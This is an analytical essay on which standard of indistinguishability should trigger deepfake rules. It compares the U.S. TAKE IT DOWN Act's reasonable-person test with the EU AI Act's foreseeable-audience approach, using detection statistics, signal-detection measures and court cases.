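# Which standard of indistinguishability should trigger synthetic media policy

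## Indistinguishable to whom, and under what conditions

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI or other software has generated or materially altered. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that shows a realistic person, place, object or event and that somebody could mistake for authentic. Many lawmakers and platforms use a test of realism to decide when their rules apply. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, covers a computer-made image if a "reasonable person" would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The European Union's AI Act uses the test of whether content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission (2026) has since interpreted that phrase at length in guidelines.

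The condition that brings a rule into force is its trigger, and triggers have very different consequences:

- **A visible label.** Under Article 50 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must disclose the fact in a way that people can see or hear.
- **A machine-readable mark.** The same article obliges the companies that supply AI generators to embed a signal that software can read. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* warns publishers that this signal does not replace the label.
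- **Removal.** The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* obliges platforms to take down intimate images when the person depicted asks.
- **Civil liability.** The person depicted can sue for damages. The U.S. Act creates no express right to do so, and NAAG, in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, calls it unsettled whether an older federal claim reaches fabricated images. (NAAG is the association of U.S. attorneys general.)
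- **A criminal penalty.** The U.S. Act provides for this too.

How much error a test of realism may make depends on what the test triggers. A mistaken prosecution can deprive someone of their liberty, which is more serious than the embarrassment a mistaken label causes a publisher.

### A relation with four parts

Whether synthetic media is "indistinguishable" from authentic media depends on which synthetic items are compared with which authentic ones, who the observer is, and the conditions under which the observer looks. A legislator who uses the word without specifying any of these has not yet set a threshold.

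Even an ideal observer, who knows how likely each possible clip is to appear among authentic items and among synthetic ones, will make mistakes where the two sets overlap. The observer's best strategy is to assign each clip to the more likely source. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) is about AI-generated text, but the mathematics holds for any two sources. When the sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum, over all possible items, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. At TV = 0, every item is equally likely to come from either source, and no one can do better than chance. Error-free detection requires TV = 1, which means that no item could have come from both sources.

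The overlap depends on what evidence the observer has. Muting a clip or cutting it to five seconds removes evidence, which may increase the overlap. Extra evidence never makes the ideal observer less accurate.

Experiments show that people's ability to detect synthetic media varies with viewing conditions. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an online test with 50,444 participants, whose accuracy was 72% when they saw an image for one second and 77% when they saw it for five. Sound made a larger difference in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), where people judged real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump with 64% accuracy on silent video and 86% with the sound on. The type of screen may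 also matter. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found computer users 3.65 percentage points more accurate than phone users, but participants chose their own device, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups of users.

People are much more likely to spot a deepfake when warned that it might be fake. When Groh and colleagues asked people whether a speech was fabricated, they identified 72% of the deepfake videos with cloned voices. A separate group, asked only what came to mind, expressed suspicion about 32.4% of such videos and 6% of the authentic ones. Some of that group may have had doubts they didn't write down, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, the unwarned group's situation is closer to ordinary scrolling.

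Context is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI-generated background in a feature film is unlikely to mislead anyone because audiences expect fiction, but a documentary that shows events untruthfully is likely to mislead them.

### Three kinds of observer

The ordinary viewer has no training or tools and represents the public that a rule is meant to protect, but ability varies widely within this group. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in a portrait test fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. A rule-maker must therefore choose whether to base the standard on the average person or on the most easily misled part of the item's likely audience.

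The expert is a trained examiner, such as a forensic analyst, who has time to inspect the item and knows what errors generators make. Experts should catch more fakes than the public does, so a rule that covers only fakes that fool an expert covers fewer items than a rule based on the ordinary viewer.

Forensic software takes in a file and returns a score. Someone must then choose the score above which a file counts as synthetic.

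People and detection tools respond to different traces in synthetic video, so the three observers can't be ranked with the tool at the top. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a September benchmark of short public-speaking videos, tested people and nine detectors on clips from seven video generators. People caught only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a real video's first frame, while three of the detectors did comparatively well on them. People caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but most of the detectors ranked those fakes as less suspicious than real footage.

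### Measuring an observer

In a hypothetical test, a viewer watches 100 authentic and 100 synthetic clips in random order and labels each one authentic or synthetic. She labels 70 of the synthetic clips synthetic, so her detection rate is 70%. She also labels 20 of the authentic clips synthetic, so her false-alarm rate is 20%. She labels 150 of the 200 clips correctly (70 synthetic and 80 authentic), so her accuracy is 75%.

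Chance level is the accuracy of someone who learns nothing from the clips, which is 50% when half are synthetic and half are authentic. In a test with 100 of each, someone who tosses a coin flags 50 synthetic and 50 authentic clips on average, and so gets 100 of 200 right. Someone who answers "authentic" every time flags none and also gets 100 right. An accuracy of 50% is therefore not enough to tell whether a person is guessing or trusting every clip.

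Chance level also depends on the proportion of fakes in the test. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake image detectors, 79% of the test images are fake, so software that labels every image "fake" is right 79% of the time.

Psychologists avoid this problem by using two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer separates the two sets, whichever answer the observer tends to favour. It is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to its position on the standard normal curve, written z: z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero. The criterion, c, measures which answer the observer favours. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, here about +0.16, which is a slight lean towards "authentic".

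Two further viewers show why accuracy is not enough. Each judges 100 synthetic and 100 authentic clips, and each is 54% accurate. The first flags 54 synthetic clips and 46 authentic ones, which gives a d′ of 0.20, so this viewer can barely see a difference. The second flags 10 synthetic clips and 2 authentic ones, which gives a d′ of 0.77, so this viewer sees a fair amount of difference but rarely flags a clip.

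An observer's accuracy depends partly on how readily it calls an image fake. Kim and colleagues showed real and AI-made portraits to 19 AI models that can read images. One model, llama-4-maverick, accepted 98.5% of the real photographs but caught only 9.1% of the fakes made with ChatGPT-4o. Another, claude-fable-5, caught every fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. It separated the two sets better than gpt-5.6-sol did (d′ of 3.41 against 3.13), yet its accuracy was lower (88.6% against 92.8%).

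The same check matters when people receive training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones in its lessons, which might have taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the shift in their criterion was small and not statistically significant, so most of the gain was probably real skill.

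The usual measure for software that returns scores is AUROC, the share of pairs of one synthetic and one authentic clip in which the synthetic clip gets the more suspicious score. The 100 synthetic and 100 authentic clips make 10,000 pairs, so if the synthetic clip does so in 8,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off for calling a clip synthetic, so a tool can rank clips well and still misclassify many of them. In *VendorBench-100*, the open-source detector that was best at ranking fake images above real ones missed a large share of the fakes because its default cut-off was so cautious.

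### What a perfect fake scores

If the 100 synthetic clips were replaced with flawless ones, which differ from authentic clips in nothing the viewer can perceive, she would still flag about 20 of them. She called 20 authentic clips synthetic for reasons such as a stiff speaker or odd lighting, and the flawless fakes would give her the same reasons equally often. The detection rate for a perfect fake is therefore the observer's false-alarm rate, here 20%, and her accuracy falls to (20 + 80) / 200, or 50%. A detection rate of 0% would suggest that the fakes look more authentic to her than authentic clips do. Such fakes always deceive her, but they are still distinguishable in the strict sense, because anyone who knew her habits could sort the clips better than chance by reversing her answers.

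In *DF26*, participants called 25.2% of the LTX 2.3 clips fake and 24.0% of the real videos fake, so they detected the LTX 2.3 clips about as often as they would have detected perfect fakes. The 25.2% comes from only 27 correct answers out of 107, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The result also applies only to volunteer students who could replay muted five-second clips up to ten times and did not know how many of the videos were fake.

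The benchmark for indistinguishability depends on the material, because people mistake real media for fakes at different rates. Adults in the portrait test called about 14% of real photographs AI-made. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that reviewers labelled real crisis footage "generated" in 22.8% of judgments. All five assigned reviewers accepted 633 of the generated videos as real. If reviewers judge independently and each has that 22.8% false-alarm rate, all five would accept a genuine video only about 27% of the time. A rule that required unanimity would then hold fakes to a standard that most real videos fail.

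### What a verdict is worth

The detection and false-alarm rates measure how often an observer labels known fakes and known real clips "synthetic". A moderator or a court instead needs to know how often a "synthetic" label is correct, which also depends on the proportion of clips that are fake.

In the invented test, half the clips were synthetic. The viewer flagged 70 synthetic clips and 20 authentic ones, so 78% of her flags were correct. At the same rates, in a feed of 10,000 clips of which 1% are synthetic, she would flag 70 of the 100 synthetic clips and 1,980 of the 9,900 authentic ones. Only about 3% of her flags would then be correct. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a much stricter observer, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and find that about 48% of its flags are correct at the same 1% share.

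| Share of clips that are synthetic | Viewer's "synthetic" verdicts that are right | Viewer's "authentic" verdicts that are right | Strict tool's "synthetic" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 99.6% | 48% |
| 50% | 78% | 73% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 23% | 99.9% |

The bottom row matters for channels full of generated clips, where "authentic" becomes the unreliable verdict. At the other extreme, where attacks are rare, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) calculate in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that 47.6% of a system's interventions are correct if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but only 0.9% are correct if one in 10,000 is. The system's AUROC is the same in both cases.

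There is no settled figure for the share of images in a general content stream that are synthetic, but *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) treats 1% as plausible. At that share, 57% of the alerts from one detector it tested would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble raised over nine times as many false alarms.

The table treats an observer's detection and false-alarm rates as constant when the share of fabrications changes, which is only roughly true of people. Groh and colleagues showed some participants 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others 16 out of 20. The group that saw more fabrications had a false-alarm rate 7.2 points lower and a detection rate 5.8 points lower, as if they expected a more even split.

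### Four questions about one clip

The discussion so far concerns whether an observer can tell synthetic media from authentic media. Policy debates mix this question up with others, at least four of which need separate answers.

Whether synthetic media looks photographic is a matter of style. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) classes generated video as photorealistic if it imitates the exactness of a camera, and puts a clip of Volodymyr Zelensky playing cards in that category even though the cards merge and vanish. The European Commission's guidelines treat photorealism as relevant but not decisive. For example, an AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake under the guidelines, however well rendered.

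Whether people believe an item is authentic often has little to do with how it looks. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a tweet that carried an AI-generated recording about Sudan's General al-Burhan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Many people rejected the tweet because it conflicted with their politics, and some accepted the recording but disputed the caption.

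Identifiability is whether viewers can tell who a piece of media shows, which is separate from whether it looks authentic. Viewers may easily recognize a president in a cartoon that nobody takes for a photograph, while a flawless portrait of a person who does not exist identifies no one. Congress treated the two concepts separately in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which gives "identifiable individual" its own definition.

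*Did AI make it?* This is a fact about the item's history, and the answer may differ from the answers to all the other questions. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who dismissed an authentic photograph of an opponent as AI-generated. An item's origin also doesn't settle whether its content is true. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes this point about provenance credentials, the signed records that some cameras and editing programs attach to a file. A valid record documents how the file was made but doesn't establish whether the event took place.

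Even within Article 50 of the AI Act, different duties depend on different tests. The duty to add a machine-readable mark depends on the content's origin, while the duty to add a visible label depends on whether people would wrongly believe the content. The company whose system generated a picture of a flying sphinx must therefore mark the file, but an advertiser who publishes the picture does not have to label it.

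## The reasonable person in United States law

American lawmakers who write a test of realism usually make a "reasonable person" the observer. The most important example is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*'s definition of a "digital forgery", which determines when publishing a fabricated intimate image is a federal crime. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

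### The definition, phrase by phrase

The image must be an "intimate visual depiction". Congress took this term from a 2022 law that lets people sue over intimate images published without their consent. As the law professor Jess Miers explains in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the term covers images of uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses or post-pubescent female nipples, and images of sexual fluids. It also covers sexually explicit conduct. Jurors can usually decide whether an image qualifies by looking at it.

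The requirement that a depiction show nudity or sexual conduct, more than the test of realism, keeps most political deepfakes out of the Act. Miers gives a viral AI-generated video of Donald Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet as an example of satire at risk, but a video without such content falls outside the definition however realistic it is. A cautious platform might still remove it.

The image must also show an "identifiable individual", someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark, appears "in connection with" the intimate image. Congress did not specify who must be able to recognize the person, so prosecutors can presumably rely on testimony from friends and relatives, or on the ordinary photographs the defendant used to make the fake.

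Because the image must be "viewed as a whole", a jury cannot decide the case on one detail. A malformed finger does not make an otherwise convincing image distinguishable. It is less clear whether "the whole" includes a caption or watermark that reveals the fake. Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms*, warned that courts applying similar state laws might not treat a clearly labelled fake as realistic.

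A pending case raises a related problem. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Arturo Hernandez published albums in which ordinary pictures of women "morph into" explicit ones. A viewer who sees a clothed woman's photograph turn into a nude knows that no camera recorded the change. But the final frames might still pass for authentic, so the result could depend on whether the jury treats the full sequence or a single frame as the whole.

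The definition's last phrase requires the image to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The comparison is therefore with real images of that person, which some viewers know much better than others. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that, in the first case to produce a conviction, the victim could tell that the sexual images of her were wrong because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. A stranger would not know what her body looked like. Her ability to spot the fake is irrelevant if the reasonable person is a stranger, but the images might not count as forgeries if the reasonable person knows what she knows. The defendant pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how much the reasonable person knows about the victim.

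Congress did not specify viewing conditions for the "reasonable person," such as screen size, viewing time, or whether the person already suspects a fake, although each of these affects how many fakes people catch.

### Who decides

In a criminal trial the jury applies the definition, unless the defendant chooses trial by judge alone. The main evidence is the image. Prosecutors can add the source photographs, the software on the defendant's devices and the victim's testimony. They don't need a forensic expert to prove that an image looks real, though one may help prove that software made it.

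For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the person depicted did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image shows, that the matter is not of public concern, and that the defendant either intended harm or caused it. The offence involving minors has no consent element and instead requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually.

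The defendant must publish the forgery "knowingly", which the Act doesn't define. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts typically take the word to require awareness of what the material is. The maker of a fake nude knows that it is fake. It is an open question whether he must also know that a reasonable person couldn't tell it was fake, which would be harder to prove.

Platforms, by contrast, have 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A valid request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The requester does not have to state whether the image is real or fake, or how convincing it looks.

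The test of realism may not apply to removal at all. In the criminal provisions Congress treated "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal provisions mention only the former. The Congressional Research Service sets out two readings:

- If the terms refer to different things, platforms have no duty to remove forgeries.
- If a forgery is one kind of intimate visual depiction, platforms must remove it. Nothing in the removal provisions then limits the duty to realistic fakes, so a crude one would count too.

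On either reading, the removal decision does not depend on a reasonable person test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, takes the broad view and tells consumers that the law applies to real images, digitally altered images and AI-made deepfakes. No court has yet confirmed that reading, and the law firm ZwillGen says that what exactly triggers the removal duty is perhaps the most significant unanswered question.

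A platform that is unsure whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers an image has good reason to remove it. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a moderator is 99% sure that an image is outside the Act, and every wrong refusal draws the full penalty, leaving the image up has an expected cost of about $531. Taking it down costs almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith when its unlawful publication seems apparent, even if it turns out to be lawful.

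NAAG contrasts the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* with U.S. copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice and penalizes frivolous claims. The Act does neither. Miers adds that it does not require people requesting removal to certify their claims under penalty of perjury.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

The criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act took effect in May 2025. The first person convicted under them was James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed his victims by phone, text and web posting, using both real and AI-generated images (Justice Department, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*). In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years, so most of that sentence must come from his other offences,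 which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men in May 2026, alleging that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women and that Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. Both are presumed innocent. In June the government seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted forged sexual images of famous women.

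These cases involve many victims and a great deal of evidence, and the only conviction among them came from a plea. They give little indication of how a jury would treat a single, moderately convincing image. Beck doubts that the Act will work well against more isolated offenders, such as a classmate or a former boyfriend who targets one person.

Enforcement against platforms started later, because Congress gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The next day, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the FTC asks the public to report platforms that miss the deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a suit against a platform by September.

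### From "appears to be" to "virtually indistinguishable"

The wording of the 2025 definition comes from an older dispute about computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. In 1996 Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which prohibited any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct but did not specify whose perception counted. The Supreme Court struck this provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

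The Court had earlier allowed bans on child pornography because making it abuses children. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a wholly computer-generated image records no crime and has no victim in its production. The 1996 wording could also have covered serious films in which adult actors play teenagers. The government argued that realistic virtual images would make it hard to prosecute people for real ones. Kennedy answered that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

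Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with part of the ruling but would have upheld the ban on virtual images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which she thought would narrow the law and reduce concerns about vagueness. Congress adopted nearly the same words in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The act covers a computer-generated image if it is "virtually indistinguishable" from a real one, meaning that an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it showed an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

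Congress also let defendants avoid conviction under the main child pornography offences by proving that no real minor was used to make the image. Realism under the PROTECT Act therefore works partly as a rule about proof, requiring the defendant to show that a realistic-looking image is not real. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* has no equivalent, and one would make no sense there because its forgery offence concerns fake images.

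The free-speech group FIRE treats the 1996 law as a warning that the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, also well-meant, could restrict lawful speech. The comparison is limited because a digital forgery always depicts a real person. In *Ashcroft* the Court did not rule on a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, and it observed that such images affect the interests of real children.

Cole reports that in August 2026 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The images in that case were allegedly "hyper-realistic", so realism alone did not remove the protection. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

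Miers considers the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 2025 test more flexible than the PROTECT Act's 2003 test because it concerns resemblance to a particular person instead of to a real child in general. Another difference may matter more as generators improve. If a viewer cannot tell whether a flawless fake is real or AI-generated, the fake meets the 2025 test, taken literally, because the viewer cannot distinguish it from an authentic image. It does not meet the 2003 test because the viewer has not concluded that it is real. Better generators therefore bring more images within the 2025 wording, while growing public suspicion takes images out of the 2003 wording even if the images never change.

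### Election deepfakes in the states

Many state election laws also depend on what a reasonable person would believe. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, covered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be an authentic record. Minnesota's 2023 law covers media "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that they show someone's actual speech or conduct. Washington State adds the condition that the altered version must give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the original. This excludes edits that nobody notices but that change nothing of substance, such as a brightened background.

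| Law | Observer | What the observer must think |
|---|---|---|
| Child Pornography Prevention Act (1996) | None named | The image "appears to be" of a minor |
| PROTECT Act (2003) | Ordinary person | The image shows an actual minor |
| Minnesota election law (2023) | Reasonable person | The person depicted really said or did this |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Reasonable person | This is an authentic record |
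| *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) | Reasonable person | Cannot tell this from an authentic image of the person |

Most of what courts have said about these election laws comes from challenges brought by Christopher Kohls. In July 2024 he posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the "ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label to a far larger audience.

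Kohls sued over two California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. One of them, AB 2839, let candidates, officials and anyone who received a deceptive item sue those who distributed it around an election. Satirists had to add a disclaimer so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law while the case continued, and in August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment. Because the law singled out speech by its content, California had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez found two such measures, answering false speech with more speech and using existing remedies such as defamation suits. He also objected that the law applied to content merely likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects.

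Even if the reasonable-person test identified realistic fakes perfectly, a law that used it could still fail for all of these reasons, because the Constitution gives false political speech protection that it does not give fraud or defamation.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled for the challengers, who by then included Musk's company X Corp. He based the ruling on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and left the First Amendment question open. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but it is a weaker defense against a later act of Congress. Greeno (2025) argues that it does not bar enforcement of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, while the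 Congressional Research Service says a platform might still contest this. Mendez is a trial judge, so his rulings do not bind other courts.

In January 2025 a federal judge refused Kohls's request to block Minnesota's law. She found that he had no standing to sue because a reasonable person would not believe that a labelled parody showed Harris's real speech, so he had little reason to fear prosecution. She also found that his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The federal appeals court for the region affirmed the decision later that year. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional, and X Corp. has brought its own challenge.

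The two states' laws treated the same kind of video differently. California's legislature assumed that satire could fool a reasonable person, so it required a disclaimer. The judge in Minnesota assumed that a label would prevent this, although Musk's repost had no label.

### The argument for the standard

Supporters of a reasonable-person test can argue that a law punishing people for what they publish must let them know in advance what it forbids, leave parody and cartoons alone, and be one that juries can apply. They can argue that a reasonable-person test meets all three requirements, so lawmakers should prefer it to a test based on an expert or software.

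The test gives fair notice in easy cases. Someone who has made a photorealistic nude of a neighbour needs no forensic tool to know that others will take it for a photograph. Notice is weaker in borderline cases, because a publisher who spots the flaws in an image may not know whether other people will. Younger people did better than older ones in the portrait test described earlier, so publishers of different ages could honestly make different predictions about the same image. The requirement that the defendant act "knowingly" would protect people who guess wrong only if courts apply it to the image's realism as well as its publication.

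The test protects cartoon parodies well, since nobody mistakes a drawing for a photograph. That is probably why the TAKE IT DOWN Act can work without the PROTECT Act's express exclusion. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a useful precedent, the Supreme Court protected a crude parody advertisement about a preacher after a jury found that readers could not reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

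Photorealistic satire is a harder case. A viewer of Kohls's video might think the voice is Harris's but realize from the words that she never said them. Whether the video passes a test of realism depends on whether the reasonable person judges the voice or the words. Miers points out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no express exception for satire, parody or protest. A satirist who publishes a realistic nude of a politician must rely on the exception for matters of public concern, a term Congress did not define.

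Juries already use the reasonable person standard to decide whether a driver was careless or an article was defamatory. Jurors have a lifetime of experience judging conduct and meaning, but a deepfake case requires them to predict what other people would perceive, after the prosecutor has told them that the image is fake. The study of fabricated political speeches found that people spot far more fakes when warned to look for them. Jurors who notice a flaw after a warning may therefore overestimate how many ordinary viewers would have noticed it, which would favour the defendant.

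The argument for the reasonable person standard is strongest when it is compared with the alternatives. An expert standard would require publishers to predict the judgment of people whose skills they lack, and a software standard would require them to predict a score that changes with the next update. But if some states can do without any test of realism, the reasonable person standard must also be defended against having no test. Williams notes that an unrealistic intimate image may be criminal in Indiana but not in Idaho or New Hampshire. Indiana's choice makes sense if the harm does not depend on anyone being fooled.

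### How people do see, or how they should

All these laws leave open what "reasonable" means. On a descriptive reading, the reasonable person is the typical viewer, and researchers could use a survey to find out how people respond. On a normative reading, the reasonable person is a viewer who takes proper care. A survey can't settle how people ought to respond, because most people may be careless.

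The descriptive reading needs a threshold for how many viewers must be fooled, and no legislature has set one. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people surveyed take a fabricated image for authentic. The typical viewer is not fooled, so the image falls outside the law. But prosecutors say that Shannon's page received at least 2.1 million visits, and if 40% of them ended in a false belief, that would be 840,000 visits. The same image could also be illegal one year and legal a few years later, as the public learned more about AI.

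The normative reading is more stable, but it can place the burden of care on the wrong person. A careful viewer considers where an image comes from and would be unlikely to trust a picture on a site called CFAKE. If that distrust were enough to make the picture distinguishable, the women depicted there would lose the Act's protection because the site's operators had been open about the forgery. The government seized the site under the Act anyway, which suggests that it takes "indistinguishable" to describe how the picture looks, regardless of its context. The words "when viewed" support this interpretation because they refer to looking at the picture, not researching its source.

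Ordinary usage does not resolve the choice. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various everyday things, and the reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. Jurors who receive no further instruction may similarly picture a viewer somewhat more careful than most people but much less careful than an examiner.

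The FTC has also had to choose whose perspective to use in advertising law. In 1944 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could protect "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". Since 1983 the agency's policy has been to consider how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand a claim. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC judges the claim from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*'s definition makes no such adjustment. Strahler sent images to his victim's mother and posted them on an adult website, and a jury would have had to apply the same reasonable person standard to both.

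## The foreseeable audience in EU law and platform rules

European Union law makes allowance for vulnerable viewers, unlike the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Anyone who publishes synthetic media professionally in the EU has to consider who is likely to see it, and may need to label a fake that would mislead only the most credulous of those viewers.

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or ..." and would falsely appear "to a person" to be authentic or truthful. The definition does not qualify "person", so a publisher cannot tell from the text alone whose perception counts. The European Commission answers this question in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), officially hosted on its page *Guidelines on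 transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

The Commission published the final guidelines on 20 July 2026, after a draft in May. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless says in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* that they have considerable practical importance. A company that fails to label a deepfake risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

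### Four criteria, all required

The content must closely resemble its subject but need not be identical to it. The publisher compares the two and considers how far the subject's distinctive features appear in the content.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission reads very broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic woman invented by a generator therefore counts. This breadth was partly a late addition. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) lists plausibly existing subjects among the final version's additions to the draft. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers only identifiable individuals because it protects the person depicted, whereas a label protects viewers, and an invented eyewitness can mislead them as easily as a copy of a real one.

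The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entities" means animals and other living things, so this criterion excludes almost nothing.

Most disputes will therefore be about false appearance. Here the Commission separates authenticity from truthfulness, and content can qualify by misleading people about either. Content is authentic if its source and how it was made are what they purport to be, and truthful if it represents the facts correctly. A video can therefore be truthful and still be a deepfake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives an example in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack did take place, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated,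 so viewers who took it for a recording were probably misled about how it was made.

Publishers have to assess whether content falsely appears authentic by considering it as a whole, including its message, where it appears, and what the likely audience expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake but is not decisive. Intent is irrelevant to this assessment. A company that honestly believes its customers will recognize a synthetic spokesman has still published a deepfake if they do not. Its good faith matters only when an authority sets the fine.

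### Which viewers count

The Commission uses a different observer for chatbots. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the supplier of a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This person is the average consumer of EU consumer law. The supplier first works out who is likely to use the system and then how observant an average member of that group is. Less is expected if the group includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and more if it consists of specialists.

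For deepfakes, the Commission says publishers must take into account the possible diversity of the foreseeable audience, and it expressly rejects using a hypothetical "average" person as the standard. If the audience is likely to include children, older people, or people who know little about AI, it "may suffice" that the content falsely appears authentic to those people.

Suppose a broadcaster expects 100,000 people to watch a synthetic clip, and 10,000 of them are over 75. Half of the older viewers and a tenth of the others believe the clip is real. That makes 14,000, or 14% of the audience, so the average viewer is not misled. Under the guidelines the clip probably needs a label anyway, because it misleads half of a group that the broadcaster expected to be watching.

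The chatbot test differs less from the deepfake test in practice than its wording suggests, because a supplier cannot use the exception to disclosure if its chatbot is open to the general public, including vulnerable people for whom its nature is less obvious. The important difference is that chatbot suppliers must disclose unless the average-person test excuses them, whereas the deepfake test determines whether there is any duty to disclose. If the deepfake test had used an average observer, vulnerable viewers would have been left without a label whenever most people could see through the fake.

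The Commission does not specify how large the misled part of the audience must be. Some minimum is needed, because a large enough audience is likely to include someone who believes even a crude fake. If each viewer independently has a 1% chance of believing it, the chance that at least one of 500 does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. On a literal reading of "a person", nearly every synthetic image of a plausible subject would be a deepfake. The Commission's examples are all recognizable groups, which suggests that one unusually gullible viewer is not enough, but no court has confirmed this.

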